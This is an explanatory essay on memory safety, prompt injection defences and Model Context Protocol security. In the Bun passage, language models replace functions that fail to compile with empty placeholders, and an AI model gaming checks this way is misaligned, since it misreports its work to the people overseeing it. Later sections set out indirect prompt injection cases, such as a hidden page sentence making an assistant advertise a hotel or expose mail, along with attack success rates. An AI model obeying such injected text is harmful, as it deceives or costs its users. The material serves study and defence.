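Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, gives programmers about as much control over the machine as C does. Its compiler rejects source code that breaks certain rules about which parts of a program may use each piece of memory. Every value has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value automatically when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the value, either many at once to read it or a single one to change it, and no borrow may outlast the value.

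The following lines try to create a use-after-free:

```
let message = String::from("hello");
let view = &message;
drop(message);
println!("{}", view);
```

The second line borrows the text, the third frees it, and the fourth would print it through the borrowed pointer. The compiler rejects the program because it uses the pointer after freeing the text. A C compiler would generally accept the equivalent program, which might appear to work for years.

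The rule about changing a value prevents a less obvious version of the same error. A list that outgrows its space may move to a larger block of memory, which makes any pointer into the old block invalid. Rust does not allow code to add to a list while a pointer into it is still in use.

The compiler usually cannot determine in advance which position of an array a program will use. Rust programs therefore check positions while they run, as Hoare's did, and stop if one is out of range. In Rust, Alexandra's program would have stopped at the ninth letter. Programmers also need code marked "unsafe" to control hardware and call C libraries, and in that code they take responsibility for some operations that the compiler cannot check. Williams-King and colleagues overlook both the run-time checks and unsafe code when they write that Rust verifies at compile time that no memory error is possible.

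### Writing only the new code safely

Google's strategy for Android is to write new code in memory-safe languages and leave most of the old code in place rather than rewrite it (Google, 2024). Arghire reports in SecurityWeek that the company is concentrating on making the two kinds of code work together.

The strategy relies on the observation that old code gets safer as people find its flaws. Let V be the number of memory flaws in a system at the start of a year. Let r be the share of them that people find and fix during the year, and N the number that new code adds. The number at the start of the next year is

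(1 − r)·V + N

Suppose that r is 30% and N is 60. A system with 200 flaws will then stay at 200, because programmers add 60 flaws each year and others remove 60. If new code stops adding flaws, the number falls to 140, 98, 69 and 48 over the next four years, even though nobody rewrites the old components. These numbers are illustrative, and the real r depends on how hard people look for flaws.

Android's record fits the pattern. *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (Dark Reading, 2024) reports 223 memory flaws in 2019 and a projected 36 for 2024, based on the count by September, an average fall of about 31% a year. Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24% over the same period, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

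The percentages exaggerate the improvement a little because the number of other flaws rose, so the fall in the number of memory errors is stronger evidence. If the 223 memory errors in 2019 were 76% of the total, there were about 70 other flaws that year, and the same calculation for 2024 gives about 114. Had the others stayed at 70, memory errors would have been around a third of the total in 2024.

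Rust also can't be the whole explanation. The 2024 projection was roughly half the 2023 count, so memory flaws had already dropped from 223 to about 70 by 2023. Before then, Google's own programmers had added very little Rust to Android and far more C++. Other memory-safe languages, mainly Java and Kotlin, probably account for some of the early decline, along with better testing and stronger defences for the old code. Google had no version of Android without the new strategy to use as a comparison.

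Under this strategy, a team that writes one component in Rust benefits from that component's safety immediately, even if every other team continues to use C++, so s in the adoption rule is well above zero for the first adopter. Signed routes and signed domain names never had this advantage. The protection is incomplete during the transition, because an error in old C code can still corrupt the memory of a Rust component in the same program. Google has therefore begun with the parts most exposed to attack. In its browser, for example, it replaced the code that reads images and fonts from the web.

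### Checking the thousandfold claim

Vander Stoep claims that Rust code in Android has more than 1,000 times fewer memory flaws per line than C and C++ code. Google found one memory flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The ratio is about 5,000, so the claim of "more than 1,000" is conservative.

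One flaw is a small number to base a rate on. By the usual statistical standard, a count of one is compatible with a true average of up to about 5.6, or 1.1 flaws per million lines. That would still be about 900 times better than C and C++, so chance variation in such a small count would not change the conclusion much.

The comparison between old and new code is more doubtful. People have been searching Android's C and C++ for flaws for well over a decade, while most of its Rust is only a few years old. If people eventually find 50 flaws in the same Rust code, the ratio falls to 100. Google's programmers may also write better C++ than they used to. If their new C++ has a tenth of the historical rate, the ratio falls again, to 10. A fair test would compare Rust and C++ that the same teams wrote in the same years for similar jobs, after equal scrutiny.

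Vander Stoep makes a similar comparison for the quality of ordinary changes. He found that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, and spent about 25% less time in review. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Teams chose which language to use for each task, so the tasks may have differed. But the result suggests that safety did not slow the work down, whereas protections for C nearly always had.

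The strongest argument for Rust in these figures comes from its unsafe code, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines. If those lines were as faulty as C, they should contain about 200 memory flaws, but Google had found one, a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images. Android's memory allocator leaves guarded gaps around large blocks, which would have turned an attack into a crash, so an older kind of defence was still useful.

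All of this supports a very large reduction, probably at least tenfold and perhaps much more, but not yet a factor of 1,000 specifically.

### Translating half a million lines in 11 days

Google's strategy leaves old code to age because rewriting it costs too much, but AI may be lowering that cost. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used language models to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from Zig into Rust. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that he was tired of fixing the resulting crashes one at a time. One crash occurred because a table moved in memory while other code still held pointers into it.

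Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it, with no time for other improvements. That estimate may be optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Other copies of the model then worked out how long each piece of data in the program had to exist, because Rust requires this information and the Zig code did not state it. After a trial with three files, up to 64 copies at a time translated all 1,448 files. For each translated file, two copies that had not written it looked for mistakes.

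The first complete version did not compile. After Sumner untangled the dependencies between its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which he used as a to-do list. At one point the models began replacing functions that would not compile with empty placeholders, so he had to change their instructions. The program then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which include more than a million checks on each of the three main operating systems. Sumner merged the translation after 11 days. The models' work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

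Users later found 19 errors that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one kind of internal check always runs in Zig. The models translated one of these into a Rust check that is left out of the finished product, so a necessary step that the programmer had put inside it was left out too.

Another of the 19 involved array checks, the kind that Hoare's customers had insisted on keeping. Bun's developers had turned them off in the Zig version for Mac and Linux to make it faster. The original code contained an off-by-one error, like Alexandra's, that normal use never reached. The translation copied the error and also made a table too small, which made the error reachable. But Rust had the checks on, so the program stopped instead of writing past the end of the array. Sumner points out that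 Zig would also have stopped if its checks had been on.

Sumner has a conflict of interest, because Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model, which he had early access to. His figures leave out his salary and the work of the following months, when his team ran 11 rounds of security review and automatically fed billions of test inputs to the new code. Some of the 128 bug fixes in the new version may be due more to this work than to Rust. A little outside evidence comes from Prisma, a database company that had memory leaks and connection failures with the old version and told Sumner that the new one handled the same situations perfectly.

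Bun was also an unusually good candidate for translation. Its tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new version unchanged, and one organisation could decide to replace everything at once. Plenty of old C code has few tests and no living author. Tests can show only that a translation behaves like the original in the cases they cover, and attackers look for cases that nobody thought to test. An independent trial would need to test the translation on inputs that the translators had never seen, and measure how much of the result was unsafe code.

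Translation costs about 31 cents a line. At that price, a billion lines of C would cost about $300 million, which is little compared with what the industry spends on software. Checking the translations and persuading people to rely on them would probably cost more than producing them.

DARPA, the agency behind ARPANET, has a programme called TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust") with a more ambitious aim than Sumner's. Sumner wanted code that closely resembled the original, to be improved later, and about 4% of Bun's Rust is still unsafe. TRACTOR is meant to produce what a skilled Rust programmer would have written, which requires a translator to work out which part of a program owns each piece of memory. C programmers often never wrote this down. If the translator can't work it out, it has to mark the code as unsafe, and the old errors may survive there.

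Bun's case makes it harder to argue that old code is too expensive to replace, an argument that will also matter for AI systems. But Bun is so far only one example, and it was a well-tested program with a committed owner.

### Changing the processor instead

CHERI protects C programs without translating them into another language. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International designed it as an extension to ordinary processors. Each pointer includes the limits of the memory it may reach and what the program may do there. A hidden tag marks the pointer as genuine, and the processor clears the tag if a program tries to alter the pointer as ordinary data. The processor checks every use of a pointer and stops the program if it exceeds those limits.

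This is close to what SoftBound does in software, but the processor checks much faster. Szekeres and colleagues noted in 2013 that protections built into hardware barely slow programs down, but they ruled out new hardware as unrealistic. Arm, whose designs are in most phones, has since built a prototype called Morello.

CHERI does not catch everything. In its usual setting, it would still let Alexandra become an administrator, because it limits the pointer to the whole account record, which includes the marker. Programmers can choose narrower limits, but these would break some legitimate C code that moves from one part of a record to the next. Preventing use-after-free requires additional software to find and cancel old pointers before the program reuses the memory. CHERI also stops a faulty program without correcting it, so an attacker may still be able to crash it.

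Most C programs need only modest changes for CHERI, but their owners have to recompile them, and users need new processors. Chip makers have little reason to produce these processors until customers ask for them, and software companies gain little by preparing for processors that hardly anyone owns. A company can write its next component in Rust without waiting for chip makers or other software companies.

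## Language models that read instructions and data as one text

A CHERI processor uses a tag to distinguish a genuine pointer from ordinary data, but a language model has no comparable tag to separate the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. Prompt injection exploits this gap by placing text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The text may come from the user, or from the author of a web page, email or document that the model reads for the user. Security researchers call the second case indirect prompt injection, and the user is usually the victim.

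### Three authors, one sequence

Suppose a company builds an assistant for people planning trips. Its instructions ask the model to write short summaries. A user asks for a summary of a web page about hotels in Lisbon. The assistant's software downloads the page, joins the three texts end to end, and splits the result into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The word "book" gets the same embedding whether the company or the web page supplied it. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next token from everything before it:

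P(next token | token 1, token 2, ..., token n)

It picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Nothing in the formula records who wrote which token.

Developers put special tokens around each message to mark whether it comes from the company, the user or a tool such as a web browser, and well-written software prevents text on a web page from producing these tokens. But the markers are still tokens in the same sequence as the messages. The model learns to respect them from examples in post-training, and it may fail to do so on text that differs from those examples.

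Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page about hotels, and someone has hidden a sentence in the page asking AI assistants to praise one hotel. A model that treats the page as data will ignore the request or report it, but one that obeys will give the user an advertisement disguised as a summary. If the assistant can also read email and make payments, the same mistake could expose private messages or cost the user money. Williams-King and colleagues summarise the problem as "LLM inputs are also LLM commands".

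A mail server in 1982 could not detect forged email because it had no way to verify who had sent a message. The assistant's software, by contrast, can identify the exact source of every token, but it has no way to make the model act on that information.

### Telephone tones and database commands

Long-distance telephone exchanges once sent each other control signals as tones on the same line that carried the conversation. In the 1960s, some American callers learned to play these tones into a handset and take control of the line, usually to make free calls. Telephone companies caught some of them, but an exchange could not reliably distinguish a caller's tone from another exchange's. In 1976 AT&T began moving the signals to separate data links that callers could not reach. This removed the cause but required new equipment across the network.

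SQL injection is a closer precedent. SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and a careless program builds an SQL command by pasting in whatever a visitor types:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The quotation marks are supposed to show where the data begins and ends. The apostrophe in O'Brien ends it too early, so the database treats the rest of the name as part of the command and returns an error. An attacker could type something that forms a working command instead. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the data separately:

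```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?
```

The database works out the command's structure before it fills in the name, so the name can no longer change what the command does.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He recalls that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites. Databases already handle commands and data differently, so parameterised queries only have to enforce that distinction. Inside a language model, there is only ever the "next token". Training a model to prefer some text, or highlighting which text is data, adds the distinction to a technology that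 lacks it.

He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with more authority than the people who may trick it. Filters that look for known phrases won't solve this, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. Developers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. For example, he recommends that a model reading somebody's text have no more privileges than that person. A model that reads email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger should not use.

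He explains why current models offer no guarantee, but he doesn't prove that no future model could. He also doesn't discuss one difference between the two problems, which is that a database can store a surname without interpreting it, while an assistant has to interpret a page to summarise it. Users sometimes want the assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as a recipe or a manager's request, so perfectly separating instructions from data would rule out some of the work they want it to do.

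### Training a priority order

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They cited operating systems with levels of access, including Multics, as precedents for a remedy. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the developer's instructions first, the user's second and text from tools last.

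"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model to follow lower-priority instructions that are compatible with higher-priority ones and to ignore those that conflict. For compatible instructions, the training data split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across priority levels, and the model was trained to write the same poem it would have written for the undivided request. For conflicting instructions, it was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority text. The training data treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting.

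This training raised resistance to attacks by up to 63% compared with a similar model without it, and by up to 34% for types of attack left out of the training. General ability stayed about the same, but on two tests the model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still succeed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this the first response based on training, but Wallace and colleagues cite an earlier method that trained models to ignore all instructions in the user's input.

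Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, brought the idea up to date at OpenAI and stated the priority rule exactly. Let B be the set of answers still allowed, and C the set that would satisfy the next role's instructions. Starting with the highest priority, the model should update B for each role:

new B = B ∩ C, if the two sets have any answers in common
new B = B, otherwise

Suppose the travel company wants summaries under 100 words and the user wants French. The allowed answers are short French summaries. If the page contains an instruction to write 2,000 words, no answer can meet all three requirements, and the model should ignore that instruction. But a short French summary could follow an instruction on the page to praise one hotel, so the rule, taken literally, would allow it. The rule also needs the principle that Wallace and colleagues used, that web pages have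 no authority to give instructions.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks whose results a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model generated attacks on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them based on their results, and GPT-5-Mini was rewarded for resisting. Some tasks rewarded it for answering harmless requests that looked forbidden, so it could not succeed by refusing everything.

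They then paid 127 people to attack the model, with bounties for success. The testers, who could revise their attempts, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. When another copy of the model checked each answer, the figure fell to 7.1%. The tasks were of the same types as in training, so the result is weaker evidence about web pages. On CyberSecEval 2, an outside test that includes instructions hidden in tool results, resistance rose only from 88% to 91%.

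The training made the model only slightly less useful. Its scores on hard science questions did not change, but the share of conversations in which graders preferred it to OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%. The protection also had limits. When Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and trained an attacking model against it, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

### Marking data inside the model

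*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings to distinguish instructions from data. A token from the instructions keeps its usual embedding. If the same token comes from data, ASIDE splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, which turns (a, b) into (−b, a). An embedding that begins 3, 1, 2, 5 would then begin −1, 3, −5, 2. The surrounding software decides which tokens are data, so a web page cannot relabel its own text as instructions.

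ASIDE can be added to an existing model without repeating pretraining. Learning a separate embedding for data from the start would require enormous amounts of text with every token labelled as instruction or data, and ordinary web text has no such labels. ASIDE instead reuses what the model has already learned and adds no parameters. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on about 52,000 ordinary examples that included no attacks.

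The ASIDE paper measured separation by inserting an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of an input. A model scores well if it obeys the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the same models with ordinary markers. On four tests of indirect prompt injection, the average success rate of attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, 15.3% to 8.8%, 45.6% to 28.1%, and 45% to 36%. The gains were uneven, and one version of Llama 2 became slightly more vulnerable on the last test. Usefulness was roughly unchanged, although one of two measures fell for one model.

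Further tests suggest that the rotation caused the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues restored the inserted text's normal embeddings, the model followed instructions in it almost twice as often. A simple classifier could also distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer of the model. Attacks still sometimes succeeded because ordinary training had not made the model consistently use this information to treat the text as data.

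ASIDE was evaluated on single exchanges and standard attacks, so it is uncertain how well it would work in a large model that works through many steps. Many published defences have failed adaptive tests, in which attackers tailor their attacks to a particular defence.

### Limiting what the text can cause

A developer can also assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions in the wrong text, and build software around it that limits the consequences. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that once an agent (a model that acts through tools) has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

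CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, applies this principle with two models. As Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a planning model sees the user's request and writes a complete program before anyone opens an untrusted page. A reading model processes the page but cannot change the program. If the user wants a summary of the hotel page sent to her friend Maria, the program might be:

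```
page = fetch(hotel_page)
summary = reader("Summarise this page", page)
send_email("maria@example.com", summary)
```

Ordinary software runs these steps. An instruction in the page may still corrupt the summary, so Maria could receive the advertisement. But the instruction cannot change the recipient or add a payment, because the planning model never processes it. CaMeL can also check each action against rules, such as allowing a calendar invitation only if the user trusts everyone on the list.

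Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, which *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes. An agent carries out tasks such as reading email or making bank transfers, and one of its tools may return a malicious instruction. The test measures what share of tasks the agent completes and what share of attacks succeed. In *AgentSys* (2026), an undefended agent based on GPT-4o-mini completed 63.5% of tasks when not under attack, and 30.7% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed less than half as many tasks.

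The *AgentSys* paper, which promotes a competing design, attributes the loss to CaMeL's rigid plans. A fixed plan fails when circumstances change, for example when a tool no longer works as expected. But *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) notes that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or rules, so rigid plans could account for about 6 of the more than 31 percentage points lost. Much of the rest may occur because a small, older model struggles to write a whole program in advance, in which case better models would lose less.

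AgentDojo may also make fixed plans look more practical than they are, because real work requires changes of plan more often than its tasks do. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. The planner has to prepare for every screen that might appear, so its programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than 4 on AgentDojo. On a test of realistic computer tasks, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the protection. An attacker could still use a misleading element on a page to make the reading model select a harmful branch that the plan already contained.

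Xiang and colleagues think agents must be able to revise their plans, and that another model should judge each revision from a narrow, structured description rather than the raw page. *Twin Agent* (2026) lets one agent explore untrusted material and send short hints to a second agent, which acts. This keeps much of the original agent's usefulness and greatly reduces successful attacks, but it offers no formal guarantee. The stricter system in *Only What You've Signed up For* allowed no successful attacks, no matter how many times the attacker tried. But the experimenters supplied ideal rules for every task. A real user would have to write those rules or leave them to a model.

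### Success rates in 2026

Developers now publish success rates for attacks on their models, and the rates vary widely with the setting. The table combines figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its later figures for Opus 4.8, and results from July and August. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports the July results of a test by the security company Gray Swan. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test.

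| Model and setting | Attempts | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, coding, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
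| Opus 4.8, coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark, Gray Swan test | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | 1 | 3.1% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's test of hidden instructions | average | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

A low success rate for one attempt can understate the risk, because attackers can try again. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured success rate was 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The lower measured rate suggests that some situations are much easier to attack than others.

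Rankings also depend on the test, so a buyer who sees only one could easily choose the wrong model. In Gray Swan's test, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least, with 43.9% of attacks on Luna succeeding within 15 attempts. OpenAI's test put them in the opposite order, with 2.94% for Luna and 3.77% for Sol (lower is better).

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if real attacks resemble the tests, this result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", agrees that training has made attacks much harder, but notes that even 6,000 failed attempts do not rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker. He still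 advises against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

### Architecture, training or deployment

Prompt injection is possible because the architecture lets any token in the input influence any later output. ASIDE shows that developers can change the architecture to label data reliably, but that the label does not stop the model from following instructions in the data. Training affects how often the model follows them, and the figures for Opus 5 suggest that training can make this much rarer, though it cannot yet provide the certainty of a parameterised query.

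Deployment determines how much harm a mistake can do. An assistant that can only display a summary may mislead its user, while one with access to her bank account may empty it. The developer who connects a model to the account is responsible for much of the risk, even though someone else designed and trained the model. Surrounding software is the only one of the three repairs that can currently guarantee anything, which it does by restricting what the agent may do.

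A company that adds such restrictions to its own agent benefits immediately, even if no other company does the same, so s in the adoption rule is high. The difficulty is c, which includes the tasks the agent can no longer complete. A competitor that leaves out the restrictions can sell a more capable product until an attack succeeds.

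## Agent protocols that spread before their security was settled

Since late 2024, a growing number of AI agents have used the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to access tools. MCP is an agent protocol, a shared format through which AI agents connect to tools, users or other agents. Before MCP, each pairing of agent and tool could need its own connecting software. Linking 10 agents to 100 tools could take 1,000 pieces of software, while a shared format takes 110, one for each agent and each tool.

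### One request, there and back

Suppose a user asks a chat application about otters. The application's MCP client, the component that handles connections, is connected to an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. The client first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it takes, and the application puts this list into the model's input.

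The model responds with a request to use the search tool. The client then sends the server a message like this one, shortened from a sample that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search", "arguments": {"q": "otters"}}}
```

The server runs the search and might reply:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
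            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Otters eat mostly fish."}]}}
```

The client uses the matching "id" to pair this response with its request. The application adds the text to the model's input, and the model uses it to write its answer. If the server first needs something from the user, such as permission to delete data, it marks the result "input_required". The client then sends the request again with the user's reply.

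This format does not distinguish a legitimate search result from a prompt injection. The server's author also writes the tool descriptions, which the model reads before it uses any tool. The full version of the request includes the client's name, but the client can supply any name, as with HELO in email.

An MCP server can be local or remote. The application starts a local server as another program on the user's computer, and this has caused a dispute about which programs an application should be allowed to start. A remote server runs elsewhere, and the application contacts it over the web, often to use the user's account with another service. Remote servers have therefore needed a way to check who is making a request.

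### Seventy thousand servers in 15 months

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Its rival OpenAI began supporting MCP across its products in March 2025. That spring, Google and IBM released protocols for communication between agents, but MCP remained the most widely used agent protocol. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies.

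Bucknall and colleagues cite Merlin Stein's estimate of over 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after MCP's release. They note that the Internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much faster MCP spread, because joining the early Internet required a computer and a network connection, while an MCP server is a small program that runs on equipment people already have.

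Use of MCP has kept growing. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs, ready-made code for building clients and servers) at more than 400 million, a fourfold increase this year. The project's announcement on the same day says close to half a billion. Neither figure counts users, since automated systems download the same code repeatedly.

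### Authorisation in stages

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, attribute this to MCP's origins as a tool for local use. Four months later, *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2025) announced an authorisation framework based on OAuth, an existing standard that lets one application use a person's account at another without learning the password. Zhou and colleagues call the framework mandatory, but the March specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) makes authorisation "OPTIONAL".

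With OAuth, the user logs in at the service that holds the account and approves an application's request for access. The service sends a code through the user's browser to the application's return address, and the application exchanges the code for a token that it attaches to later requests. The service must identify the application and check that the return address belongs to it, because a code sent to the wrong address may give a stranger access to the account.

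Developers usually register their applications with each service in advance. MCP clients can't do this easily, because nobody knows beforehand which servers their users will want. The March specification therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which a client registers itself automatically and supplies its own name and return address. Servers could set their own rules about which clients to accept, but Bucknall and colleagues report that many server developers lacked the expertise to do this correctly.

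In the November 2025 revision, client ID metadata documents became the preferred method. The client's identifier is now an HTTPS address where its developer publishes a document listing the client's name and permitted return addresses. The service fetches this document and checks the request against it. An impostor that copies a well-known client's name still can't publish a document on that client's domain. This method was practical partly because HTTPS was already nearly universal.

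| Revision | Authorisation | Automatic registration |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | no requirement | not included |
| March 2025 | optional | recommended |
| November 2025 | optional | kept as a fallback |
| July 2026 | further checks added | deprecated, but still works |

According to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client following the latest revision, of 28 July 2026, should first use an existing registration if it has one, then a published document if the service supports that, then automatic registration, and ask the user to enter the details only as a last resort. The maintainers can remove automatic registration in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, or in a later one, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026).

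A service can add the new method with little disruption, because old clients keep working. But this adds little security while automatic registration remains available, since an attacker can still use it even if every honest client has switched. The service gets the full benefit only when it turns automatic registration off, which shuts out every client that still needs it. Bob faced the same choice about Alice's unsigned message. A removal date helps by giving everyone the same deadline, but it would apply only to the specification. A server whose owner never updates it will keep accepting automatic registrations.

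### What 96.6% is a percentage of

Zhou and colleagues found a flaw related to automatic registration in 96.6% of the servers they tested. They looked for candidates using two search engines that catalogue devices on the Internet, then contacted each one to see whether it behaved like an MCP server. They checked 100 of the confirmed servers by hand, and all but one were MCP servers.

| Stage | Servers |
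|---|---|
| Candidates from the search engines | 28,715 |
| Live remote MCP servers | 7,973 |
| Using OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertising automatic registration | 1,118 |
| Tested | 119 |
| With a registration flaw | 115 |

Zhou and colleagues arrived at the 119 servers by removing 387 duplicates, 32 that turned out to need no authentication, 573 that they could not test and 7 that behaved abnormally. The tested servers are therefore not a random sample, and all of them used the old method. Of the servers that could not be tested, 316 were behind strict company access controls, and their owners probably take more care than most, so the true rate among all servers with automatic registration could well be lower.

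A server counted as flawed if it registered a client with an unsuitable return address or accepted a client that had never registered. Some of these failures are close to what automatic registration was meant to allow, since its purpose is to let unknown clients connect without approval. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the method than against its implementers. Zhou and colleagues confirmed each flaw by hand but, for ethical reasons, did not carry any attack through to real users' data, so they did not measure how many accounts an attacker could have taken over.

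Every tested server had at least one flaw, and there were 325 flaws in total. Many were ordinary OAuth mistakes or concerned the user's consent page.

Zhou and colleagues also found that 3,233 of the live servers, or 40.55%, let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of those they examined were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one company had mistakenly exposed an internal customer database with more than 5,000 records. The choice of registration method makes no difference to a server like that company's, because the owner never turned authorisation on.

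### The dispute over local servers

Local servers don't use this system. The application's configuration contains a command for starting each one, and the official SDKs pass that command to the operating system without checking it. On 15 April 2026, the software security vendor OX Security published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which criticises this behaviour as an architectural decision rather than a coding error and warns that it could give attackers control of any system running a vulnerable version. The danger arises when someone other than the user can influence the configuration.

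OX put the exposure at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. Those figures seem to measure how widely people use MCP, and are weak evidence of how many products let an outsider affect the configuration. Results from individual products are better evidence. SecurityWeek reports more than 30 accepted disclosures and more than 10 serious vulnerabilities patched, and ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes the researchers as saying they had run commands on six official services of companies with paying customers.

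According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP. MCP's design assumes that the configuration is trustworthy, so whoever builds the application is responsible for protecting it. The maintainers later clarified this in the Model Context Protocol security policy, which lists intentional behaviours that they do not treat as vulnerabilities. ARMO, another security vendor, also thought OX had overstated its case. It pointed out that Jupyter, a popular data analysis tool, has started programs from configuration files since about 2015 without anyone calling this a critical flaw.

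One proposed fix was for clients to start only verified servers that came with a manifest, a published file describing the server. This would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Server authors would have had to publish manifests, and client developers would have had to enforce the rule.

Anthropic has a reasonable point, since an application has to start its tools somehow, and a user who writes her own configuration is in no danger from it. But the patched products suggest that some developers did not realise they had to protect the configuration. Berkeley's developers made the same mistake when their Unix tools relied on a guarantee that TCP's designers had never given. Leaving MCP as it is avoids breaking existing servers, but it makes security depend on every future developer remembering the same precaution, much as C depends on programmers to check lengths.

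### Whether the cost is already rising

Bucknall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that problems like these will become harder to fix as MCP grows. They describe practical obstacles, such as upgrading without interrupting service or breaking old software, and economic ones, such as the lack of any benefit from adopting a protection before others do. Because MCP is subject to network effects, they expect it to face both kinds, as the Internet's protocols did. They cite the switch to a new registration method as an early example.

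They also say they have not shown that MCP has a security deficit now. They claim that the conditions for one exist, and they recommend studies to find out whether it does. This makes it hard to justify their further conclusion that the Internet's difficulties are a "lower bound" for what agent protocols could face.

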